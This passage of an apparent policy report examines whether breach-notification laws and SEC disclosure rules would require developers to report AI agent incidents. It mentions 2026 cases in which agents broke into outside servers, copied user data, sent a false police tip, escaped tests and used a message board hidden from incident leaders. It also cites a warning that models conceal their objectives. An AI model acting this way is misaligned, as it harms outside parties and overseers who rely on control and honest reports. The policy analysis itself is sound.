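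Breach notices are short. In California, they follow set headings, such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved", and include advice on how recipients can protect themselves. The GDPR requires a description of the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response. It also requires companies to keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. Reporting to the authority and notifying individuals are separate duties, and companies must notify individuals only of more serious breaches, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues explain in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2023).

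Penalties under the state laws can be small. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) lists maximum civil penalties of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida. If a company would lose $20 million once a breach became public, whether or not it disclosed the breach itself, then even with Florida's maximum penalty, disclosure is cheaper only if the breach has at least about a 98% chance of surfacing anyway. Sixteen states also let affected people sue over a failure to notify. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

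### Effects on identity theft and security

Legislators hoped that notices would help people protect themselves and that bad publicity would push companies to improve their security. Romanosky and colleagues measured the laws' overall effect on identity theft using complaints made from 2002 to 2009 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare each state before and after its law with states that had not yet acted. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had legislated sooner, a pattern that would have distorted the comparison.

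In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. An earlier version estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

The estimate is hard to interpret because the complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including theft from stolen wallets and mail. Breaches caused at most 35% of the cases with a known source. If total complaints fell by 6.1% and the whole fall came from breaches, breach-related theft must have fallen by at least 17%. That would be a surprisingly large effect, since many people ignored the notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had disregarded a breach notice. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people notified took up free credit monitoring.

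Vaaler and Greenwood extended the analysis to 2019. They also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches under any type of state law.

Their result for breaches has a weakness that Romanosky and colleagues had already pointed out. A notification law changes how many breaches become known. Suppose a law prevents a fifth of breaches but raises the share that becomes public from 50% to 62.5%. The number of publicly known breaches stays the same even though fewer occur. National companies also had to comply with California's law from the start, so their customers in other states may have benefited before those states passed their own laws. That would make the later laws look less effective than they were.

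In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studies each provision of the laws separately. He compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states that had shown similar trends until then.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| Duty extends to encrypted data | About −10% |
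| Basic duty to notify individuals, or a right to sue | −3% to −5% |
| Company must notify even when it judges the risk low | About +5% |

The last figure may mean that unnecessary notices make people careless, or that a worrying letter prompts more people to file a complaint, since Kesari, like the others, counts reports of identity theft and not actual thefts. States that adopt one strict provision may also enforce their other laws more vigorously, and the method cannot fully separate the effect of the provision from that of the enforcement. Even so, his results give some reason to think that a report to an authority does more good than a letter to each victim. This matters for AI agents because many of their incidents have no individual victims.

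The evidence on reputation is weaker than its main study suggests. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined the 2014 breach at Home Depot, in which hackers stole 56 million card numbers. Customers could easily switch to the rival chain Lowe's only if it had a store nearby, so the study compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, over 20 weeks. It found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost revenue, and concluded that breach laws may be ineffective because customers do not punish companies.

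But the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.09, it is compatible with anything from a 16% fall in sales to a 19% rise, and a retailer would notice a 16% fall. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The data also came from one bank's debit cards, and the comparison would miss customers who stayed away from all the stores equally.

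### Which breaches lead to lawsuits, and which stay hidden

Only some notifications lead to lawsuits. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, studied the court records of more than 230 federal suits filed between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times as high when people had lost money, and one-sixth as high when the company had offered free credit monitoring. For a breach that otherwise had a 4% chance of leading to a suit, financial loss would raise the chance to about 13%, and free monitoring would cut it to about 0.7%. Companies settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged financial loss or when a court had certified a class action.

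These figures suggest that a company can reduce D, the cost of disclosure, by helping the victims. They do not prove it, because companies that offer monitoring may also have better lawyers or more careful security. The study also covers only breaches that became public, so it cannot show how many companies kept quiet because they feared being sued.

Amir, Levi and Livne studied cyberattacks on listed companies from 2010 to 2015, comparing attacks that the companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders exposed. In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for disclosed attacks and 3.56% for withheld ones. The researchers' summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), concludes that companies hide the more severe attacks. Two other measures of severity, including one based on the type and number of records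 stolen, gave the same result.

They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure comes from a model of share prices, not from observing managers' decisions. Part of the larger fall in share prices could also be investors punishing the concealment. The sample contains no attacks that stayed secret, so it can't be used to measure how many there were.

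Amir and colleagues think fear of litigation is probably the usual reason companies stay silent. But they also found that companies in high-technology industries, which they treat as facing a higher risk of lawsuits, disclosed more often. In the disclosure inequality, litigation raises both D and P, and it may have raised P more than D among these companies.

A vague duty to report makes it easier to stay silent. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required them to report it than where the threshold for reporting depended on their own judgement.

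Other breaches go unreported because nobody can tell what the intruder took. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* cites a statement by Australia's privacy regulator that several organisations had decided a ransomware attack was not a reportable breach because of a "lack of evidence" that anyone had accessed or copied data. A company with poor logs can therefore avoid a duty to report that would apply if its logs were good. Developers that do not keep or read their agents' transcripts would be able to avoid a duty to report misbehaviour in the same way.

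Bisogni and colleagues show that many breaches stay out of public view even after companies have sent their notices. In 2014, about 40% of all publicly known American breaches came from four states whose attorneys general published every notification letter, although those states had only 15% of the population. Some of the letters came from national companies, so the four states were not simply breached more often. In other states, companies sent comparable letters that never appeared on a public list. The researchers also found that states with a risk-of-harm exception report fewer breaches. Some of the unreported breaches were presumably trivial, but nobody outside the companies could check.

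*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) tried to count unreported attacks in the Netherlands by linking police records, the files of an incident response company and the websites where criminals name their victims. When separate lists overlap very little, there are probably many more cases that none of them contains. The paper estimated that there were 138 attacks on large Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022 and concluded that about 41% were reported to the police. The true share may be lower, because the paper's table shows police records for only 48 of the 138 (35%), and the 41% matches the share of attacks found in any of the lists. Reporting a crime to the police is also a different decision from notifying customers under a breach law.

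The same method could help estimate the number of agent incidents, because developers' logs and outsiders' findings are separate lists. If a developer knew of ten intrusions, outsiders had found eight, and four appeared on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful when an outsider's discovery prompts the developer to search.

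The laws also haven't reliably made companies report breaches faster. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of thousands of notices to state attorneys general, in which the time from attack to report grew significantly after 2017, when nearly every state already had a notification law.

### Where the template fits agents and where it does not

A company's duty to report a data breach depends on whether someone took a kind of information listed in the law. A duty to report an agent incident would depend on what the operator had told the agent to do and whether the agent departed significantly from those instructions. People in the same company can disagree about both. For example, the agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police was arguably doing as it was told. The studies of breaches suggest that companies use this kind of discretion to report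 less.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim that runs the damaged system. Breach law places the duty to notify on that victim. An agent incident originates in the developer's own system, and the affected organisation may not know about it. A breached company can also present itself as the victim of a crime, which a developer cannot do, so disclosure is probably more damaging for the developer.

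California's rule for companies that hold other people's data offers a partial solution, because it makes the party that knows about a breach tell the party that has to deal with it. A similar rule could require a developer to tell the owner of the system its agent entered, who would then tell any affected customers. When Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a company's database, the company could not have notified its users before it knew about the intrusion. Anthropic's message would have started the company's own deadline for notifying them.

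Consumers often ignore breach letters, partly because they can do little in response. An organisation that learns an agent has copied its access keys can replace them within the hour, so a single notice may achieve more than thousands of letters to consumers. But other agent incidents affect nobody outside the developer, or affect someone who can no longer do anything about them. For example, the US State Department had already left Anthropic's visa applications unprocessed by the time it heard where they came from.

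The encryption exemption works because it replaces a judgement about harm with a technical fact. The closest equivalent for agents is probably proof that the agent acted only on systems the developer owned. Kesari's finding on encrypted data is a reason to keep such an exemption narrow. Anthropic believed its tests had no internet connection, and an exemption based on that belief would have excused it from disclosing its most serious intrusions.

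Breach notices contain little that would help another company avoid the same failure. Only 39% of the letters that Bisogni and colleagues read gave the number of people affected. A letter may mention hacking or a lost laptop, but it seldom explains why the defences failed. Lawyers often run the investigation so that its findings stay privileged. No breach statute requires anything like the step-by-step account needed for an AI agent incident.

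Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries and offers a reason for such gaps. Few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold somebody accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Breach laws serve accountability and self-protection, and they leave out the kind of detail researchers need to learn why agents misbehave.

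### Three events under breach law

The Hugging Face intrusion looks most like an ordinary breach, but American law would have applied only if the agents took the types of personal information it lists. A company's own access keys do not count, although they were among the most dangerous things the agents took. The GDPR is broader, because access to any personal data can be enough. Under either system, Hugging Face would have had the duty to notify. OpenAI would have had no duty to say that the agents were its own or to describe the earlier warnings.

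Breach law does not cover the Philadelphia tip, because the agent gave the police false information and took nothing from them. The police still had a practical interest in knowing that the tip was false. If the site had not marked it as spam, detectives might have spent time looking for a person who did not exist, or questioned someone who happened to match the description.

Some near misses involve no outside party. In August, for example, Anthropic found misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising anyone else's systems. No data was stolen, and there was nobody to notify. The most useful part of breach law for such cases is the internal record of minor breaches that the GDPR requires, which an authority can ask to see, though it covers only breaches of personal data.

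| Event | Does breach law apply? | Who must act | What stays unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Only if agents reached protected personal data | Hugging Face | OpenAI's role, the earlier warnings and the cause |
| Philadelphia tip | No | Nobody | Everything |
| Anthropic's misconfigurations | No | Nobody | Everything |

### A trigger that covers all three

Lowering the harm threshold would not be enough, because two of the three events involve no data. The smallest workable change is probably to replace the stolen data with an outside system, move the duty to the developer and add failed safeguards. The trigger might then read:

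> A developer must report when it discovers that an AI agent it was running acted on an outside system that no person had approved by name for that run, or that a safeguard against such action had failed.

An agent would "act on" a system if it entered or changed data, used credentials, or obtained non-public information. Reading a public web page would not count.

The Hugging Face intrusion meets this test because nobody at OpenAI had approved Hugging Face's servers as a target. The Philadelphia tip meets it because Anthropic's process had picked the police site at random, and the agent then submitted a form there. The misconfigurations meet it because it also covers failed safeguards. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent had disobeyed, lied or caused harm. The developer would report every case to an authority and also notify the system's owner where there was one.

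The wording covers only agents that the developer runs itself, so it would not apply to the case of the Australian customer whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system. Extending it to customers' agents would also cover an enormous number of ordinary errands, and the developer often does not know what the customer approved.

It also creates work before anything goes wrong. Staff would have to list the outside systems each run may act on, which would slow research that uses the live web. A developer could try to avoid this by approving every site in advance, so the approval has to name the specific system.

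Checking compliance would also be expensive. The first scan in Anthropic's larger search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If an AI reviewer cleared 99% of those and people spent ten minutes on each of the rest, the human review would take about 15,000 hours, or a year's work for eight to nine staff. Besides the four intrusions, this broader trigger would have covered the false tip, the visa forms and an unknown number of smaller cases. Kesari's result for low-risk breaches suggests that it would be a mistake to send victims urgent notices about all of these. An authority could accept reports of the minor ones in batches.

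Much of this burden comes from the wording about failed safeguards, which also has a loophole. A developer that never installed a safeguard has no failure to report. Treating a missing safeguard as a failed one would close the loophole, but it would also make nearly every run with open internet access reportable, which could mean millions of reports from one company. A separate rule requiring certain safeguards would be less burdensome.

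Developers also have the least reason to report near misses. Outsiders will almost never discover one on their own, and a report could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Suppose reporting a near miss adds $1 million to the developer's expected legal costs, and the chance that it would surface anyway is 1%. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $99 million for reporting to be cheaper. Legislatures are unlikely to set a fine that large for an event that harmed nobody, so a requirement to report near misses would depend on inspections, or on protecting developers from the legal consequences of what they report.

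## Investor disclosure and the test of materiality

Breach laws rarely cover a near miss, because no data has leaked. US securities law can in principle, because its test is whether an event matters to investors, and an event that has cost nothing so far may still reveal a risk of a large loss. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares when the incidents of summer 2026 occurred, so the regular reporting duties of listed companies did not apply to them. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public, which brings those duties.

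### The reasonable investor

Materiality is how important an event must be before a duty to disclose applies. The US Supreme Court set the test in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a dispute over what two companies left out when asking shareholders to approve a takeover. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), restates the test in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), saying a fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An omitted fact must also significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, so a fact investors already know does not meet the test.

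*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, was negotiating a merger that was still uncertain, but it denied the talks three times. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply sued. The court held that the materiality of such an event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. The court did not prescribe a formula, but the simplest way to do this is to multiply the two.

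A company does not have to disclose every material fact. The court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. In 2024, it confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main provision against misleading statements. They can still sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

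### A small loss that signals a large one

Suppose a developer has a stock market value of $100 billion. One of its agents escapes from a test and enters a stranger's server, and the clean-up costs $2 million, or 0.002% of the company's value. That loss alone would not interest any investor. But the escape also shows that the company's containment is weaker than investors thought, so a disaster that would destroy $50 billion of the company's value is more likely than they thought.

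The law sets no fixed percentage for materiality. If investors care about news that changes a $100 billion company's value by 1%, or $1 billion, then whether AI misbehaviour is material depends on how much more likely a disaster now appears.

| Rise in the chance of disaster | Expected loss | Share of company value | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $250 million | 0.25% | No |
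| 2 percentage points | $1 billion | 1% | Borderline |
| 5 percentage points | $2.5 billion | 2.5% | Yes |

Two careful engineers could easily disagree about whether the right figure is 0.5 or 5, because published rates of misbehaviour vary so widely with the setting. A company that would rather stay silent can choose a low estimate in good faith, and a court would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

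Investors have already allowed for some risk, so materiality depends on how much the escape increases it. If they assumed a 3% chance of disaster and the escape raises it to 4%, the expected loss grows by $500 million, which is below the threshold. A developer that has warned investors at length about rogue agents may therefore find it easier to treat the next escape as immaterial, while one that has promised tight containment will find it harder. The threshold also rises with the company's value. At a company worth $1 trillion, the same $50 billion disaster would have to become 20 percentage points more likely for the increase in expected loss to reach 1% of that value.

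### Four business days

In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, a rule specifically for cyber incidents, to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, and it must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and material effects, but may omit technical details that would hamper the company's response.

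The Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and a second can add 30 more. In extraordinary national security cases, a third can add another 60.

The deadline runs from the date a company determines that an incident is material, so the time it takes to decide adds a further delay between detection and publication. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had judged the Hugging Face intrusion material on 20 July, the day it made the connection, it would have had to file by 24 July. A judgement on 3 August would have moved the deadline to 7 August.

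The rule may well not have covered the intrusion. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information on them. This definition fits a company that has been hacked much better than a developer whose agent did the hacking, because the systems the agent endangers belong to someone else. OpenAI's agents also took control of a service inside OpenAI, which would probably count, but the company could have reported that part without mentioning Hugging Face. The false tip to the Philadelphia police did not jeopardise Anthropic's systems or information.

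### Filings that did not find a material effect

Several early filers reported an incident without concluding that it was material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that state-sponsored hackers had read senior employees' emails. The company said the attack had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. A month later UnitedHealth used similar language about an attack on Change Healthcare, its payments subsidiary, though the attack went on to cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024.

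These were not unusual. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. The count includes follow-up filings and some made under another item, so it measures how informative the filings were, not how many incidents were trivial. In May 2024 the SEC official responsible for company filings asked companies to use Item 8.01 instead for incidents they considered immaterial or had not finished assessing.

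Filing early and saying little is a sensible way to manage legal risk. A company loses little by filing unnecessarily, but it may have to defend a delay. The SEC has given companies limited protection from fraud claims based on a missed filing. That protection does not cover misleading filings, and a short filing contains fewer statements that could later prove wrong.

### What the SolarWinds case taught companies to write

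SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates that up to 18,000 customers may have installed. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case.

| Statement | What the SEC alleged | Ruling |
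|---|---|---|
| Security statement on the website | It claimed strong passwords and access controls that staff knew were poor | Claim survived |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | They exaggerated the company's commitment to security | Dismissed as too general for investors to rely on |
| Risk factors in regular filings | They were generic despite known weaknesses | Dismissed because they warned of the danger clearly enough |
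| Filing made just after the discovery | It omitted earlier attacks on customers | Dismissed as a fair account for such an early stage |

The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

The ruling on the early filing should reassure developers, since Engelmayer declined to judge a hurried account by what investigators learned later. The rest of the decision favours companies that speak in general terms. The surviving claim concerned specific, checkable promises, and much of the evidence against them came from employees' presentations and messages about weak security. The company's general boasts and broad warnings created no liability. Engelmayer also noted that describing a risk in great detail can help attackers, which gives companies a respectable reason to be vague.

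A broad warning does not always protect a company, though. In October 2024 Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already taken data in two intrusions linked to SolarWinds. Investors also sued Google's parent, Alphabet, over its disclosures after a software bug had left data from the social network Google+ open to outside apps. Google found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, so in this report's terms the bug resembled a near miss. Staff warned internally that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

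A payment of that size changes the disclosure inequality. If disclosure costs $20 million (D) and the penalty for concealment is $350 million (P), disclosure is cheaper once the incident has about a 5% chance of surfacing. With a $1 million penalty, the threshold was 95%. But investors can recover only if they lost money when the truth came out, and news of a minor agent incident may not move the share price.

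### The SEC's review of its rules

The SEC has been moving towards less disclosure. Banking associations petitioned it in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. In January 2026 Atkins opened a wider review of Regulation S-K, which governs most of the non-financial content of company filings. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked how the SEC could avoid compelling immaterial disclosure. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* listed October 2026 as the date for a proposal on disclosure practices, so final changes were unlikely before 2027.

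By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters. Atkins spoke favourably of one suggestion, a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit immaterial information that Regulation S-K would otherwise require. This would make little difference to Item 1.05, which already depends on materiality, but it could reduce the detail in the annual description of cyber risk management that Item 106 requires. Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* describes a separate idea for simplifying Item 106 so that it does not risk "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". For AI agents, that pressure to change practices would be one of the main benefits of disclosure.

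The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, which could also delay disclosure. If a company discovered an incident in late August that did not require a Form 8-K, it might then first disclose the incident in an annual report around the end of February instead of a quarterly report in November.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (Form S-1) on 1 June, before searching its records for intrusions. It made the document public on 26 October, after disclosing four intrusions. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

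Several of the warnings concern agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one about Anthropic's use of Claude to write code and do research, including safety research. Anthropic says misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities or "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

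The prospectus also covers customers' agents. Free Press Journal gives the examples of an agent deleting data or making financial transactions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether the law treats an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions bind the person who deployed the agent. These are reasons for a wide estimate of magnitude in the *Basic* test, but they do little to help an investor estimate probability.

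Anthropic's SEC filing describes some risks as possibilities and others as things that have already happened. The passage about internal use is conditional, although Claude had by then acted outside its intended limits several times. Anthropic is more direct about its safeguards, conceding that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. An investor would struggle to argue that the conditional wording hid the four intrusions, because Anthropic's own public reports had made them part of the total mix of information. Anthropic would be more exposed to that claim over an intrusion of similar severity that it had not made public.

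Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to buyers for a materially misleading registration statement even if the error was innocent. That gives a developer a reason to disclose incidents before it sells shares, and perhaps to look for them. Choosing not to look is less attractive than it would be under a law that penalized only knowing concealment. Careful drafting can restore some of the advantage of not looking, because a developer takes less risk by writing that it knows of no other intrusions than by writing that there were none. Once the shares are trading, an ordinary fraud claim requires intent or recklessness, so a developer that didn't know about an incident is again harder to hold liable.

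Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger despite including 69,800 words of warnings. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He could be right, since warnings of that length can protect a company from lawsuits without showing readers which dangers it takes most seriously.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the company had also filed a draft by June and that its listing is now expected in 2027.

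### Incidents that matter for safety but not for the share price

Atkins argues that materiality is "inherently rooted in financial considerations" and that material information must at least help investors evaluate their returns. On this view, a company need not disclose an incident that would not affect those returns, even if researchers would learn a great deal from it about misaligned agents.

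The gap between shareholders' losses and the harm to the world is greatest for catastrophic risks, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an incident reveals an extra 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, a fiftieth of the total. An index fund would also lose on its other holdings, but the materiality test normally concerns the value of the company's own shares.

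Ordinary incidents are also small relative to a large developer's finances. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the $20 million disclosure cost used in the earlier examples is less than three hours' revenue. The four intrusions might still be material as a sign of worse incidents to come, but it would be very hard to call the false police tip and the visa forms material, except because of the White House's reaction to them.

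An incident can matter more to a competitor than to the developer responsible. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Anthropic's investors would therefore want to know about near misses at OpenAI, but OpenAI has no duty to disclose them to those investors, and Anthropic cannot disclose near misses it does not know about.

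Investor law may do more good through the internal procedures it requires. Listed companies must maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the executives who sign the filings. In July, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board, although some of their own responders did. With working controls, the responders might have reported it upwards, if anyone had recognised it as important to investors. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. This raises q, the chance that a hidden incident surfaces, but only for conduct that breaks securities law.

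*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. This would need a different system of enforcement, because only the SEC, other public authorities and people who bought the shares can sue over a misleading prospectus, and the owner of a server that an agent broke into usually has no shares.

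## How breach lawsuits changed what companies write down

When customers sue over a data breach, the investigators' report is often the most useful document they can obtain. It explains how the hackers got in and what might have stopped them. Many lawyers who manage the response to breaches now tell investigators not to write one. This practice is the closest direct evidence that fear of lawsuits can damage the investigation of an incident as well as its disclosure.

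### Why lawyers hire the investigators

A company that suspects a breach often calls an outside lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), the main study of this practice, cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Insurers encourage the arrangement, often by connecting the emergency number on a cyber insurance policy to a law firm.

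Companies involve lawyers in breach investigations partly to keep the findings out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give advice. A separate rule, work-product immunity, covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can usually obtain server logs, but if either protection holds, they cannot obtain the consultant's explanation of what the logs mean.

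After a breach, a company would need to do most of the investigation even if nobody could sue, because it has to remove the intruder and repair its systems. Courts therefore have to decide whether the investigation report served mainly a legal purpose or a business one.

### The Capital One ruling

In July 2019 the bank Capital One confirmed a breach that exposed the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later they signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security company. Mandiant was to work under Debevoise's direction and deliver its report to Debevoise, not to the bank. Customers sued and asked for the report.

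In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. Judge Anthony Trenga applied a two-part test. The first part required that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and it plainly was. The second required the bank to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without that prospect, and the bank failed to do so. Mandiant had worked for the bank under contract since 2015, and an agreement from January 2019 already covered the same services. The bank had paid for the report from a retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the payments as legal expenses. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant had received copies.

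Other courts have weighed similar facts and reached different results.

| Case | Protected? | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Yes | A separate team ran an ordinary investigation alongside the lawyers' one |
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | The report went to outside lawyers, and the internal response team did not get the full version |
| Premera, 2017 | No | Mandiant's work stayed the same after lawyers took over its supervision |
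| Capital One, 2020 | No | The investigators' contracts before and after the breach were nearly identical |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | No | The company shared the report with technical staff and the FBI, and its supposed second investigation left no evidence of any work |

McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins* describes another case, in which the court ordered the defendant, McMenamins, to hand over a report even though a lawyer had commissioned it to help give legal advice.

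A company can also lose work-product protection by telling the people affected what it found. The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling against a company that had given a short forensic analysis to outside organisations that might sue it. The court held that this waived protection for the full report, because the short version revealed its scope, methods and findings. An AI developer that sends a technical summary to an organisation its agent broke into would take a similar risk. The safest notification for the developer is therefore a bare list of facts, which is less useful to the victim than an explanation.

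The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a more protective view in October 2025. Shareholders of the energy company FirstEnergy wanted its internal investigations of a bribery scheme, and a lower court had ordered the company to produce them because it had used the results for business decisions. The Sixth Circuit overturned that order while the case was still under way, which is rare, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025). The court warned that the order would discourage frank communication between companies and their lawyers, and held that FirstEnergy had not waived work-product protection by showing documents to an auditor, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp. Mandamus Decision*.

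Defence lawyers writing in the Legal Intelligencer think the decision strengthens the protection of breach reports, but it may help less than they hope. They say documents with a business use stay protected only if the company would not have produced them in substantially similar form without the threat of litigation. Capital One failed almost exactly that test. A company accused of bribery may investigate mainly because it expects charges, but a hacked company has to find out how the hacker got in whether or not it expects a lawsuit.

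### What lawyers and investigators told researchers

Schwarcz and colleagues drew on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. The detailed questions about legal strategy went to 23 of the lawyers.

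None of those 23 always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Another lawyer explained that plaintiffs fight hard for a report, so it is much easier to tell them "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

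Written breach reports are a biased sample. Some lawyers were more willing to request one when the company had strong defences and the hackers got in anyway, and least willing when the findings were bad. Anyone who studied only the written reports would conclude that breaches mostly happen to careful companies. Lawyers also edit the text. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

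Many lawyers keep recommendations out of breach reports. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can cite the other six after the next breach. Recommendations also make a report look like business advice, which weakens the claim that it is legally privileged. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the advice orally, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Without written recommendations, technical staff also have no document to support a request for repair money, and the advice may be lost when the person who heard it changes jobs.

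The staff who know the systems best may hear little of what the investigators found. Lawyers often limited strategic discussions to a few decision-makers, and some asked technical employees to leave a call once they had answered questions.

Insurers almost never receive written findings, although they pay for many of the investigations. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. A broker told the researchers that lawyers sometimes showed insurers slides but did not let them take photographs. Most insurers accepted this because a report could help plaintiffs in a lawsuit that the insurer would also pay for. But some underwriters complained that they could not learn which security measures work.

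Regulators got more cooperation when they had power over the company. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC, because damaging that relationship would hurt the client more than waiving privilege. Many lawyers thought cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wasn't worthwhile, because they expected it either to lack the staff to prosecute or to punish the company regardless. A state insurance regulator could usually compel answers by threatening to revoke a licence. An authority that receives reports of agent incidents would probably need a similar threat to get companies to disclose more than the minimum.

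### How much the interviews can prove

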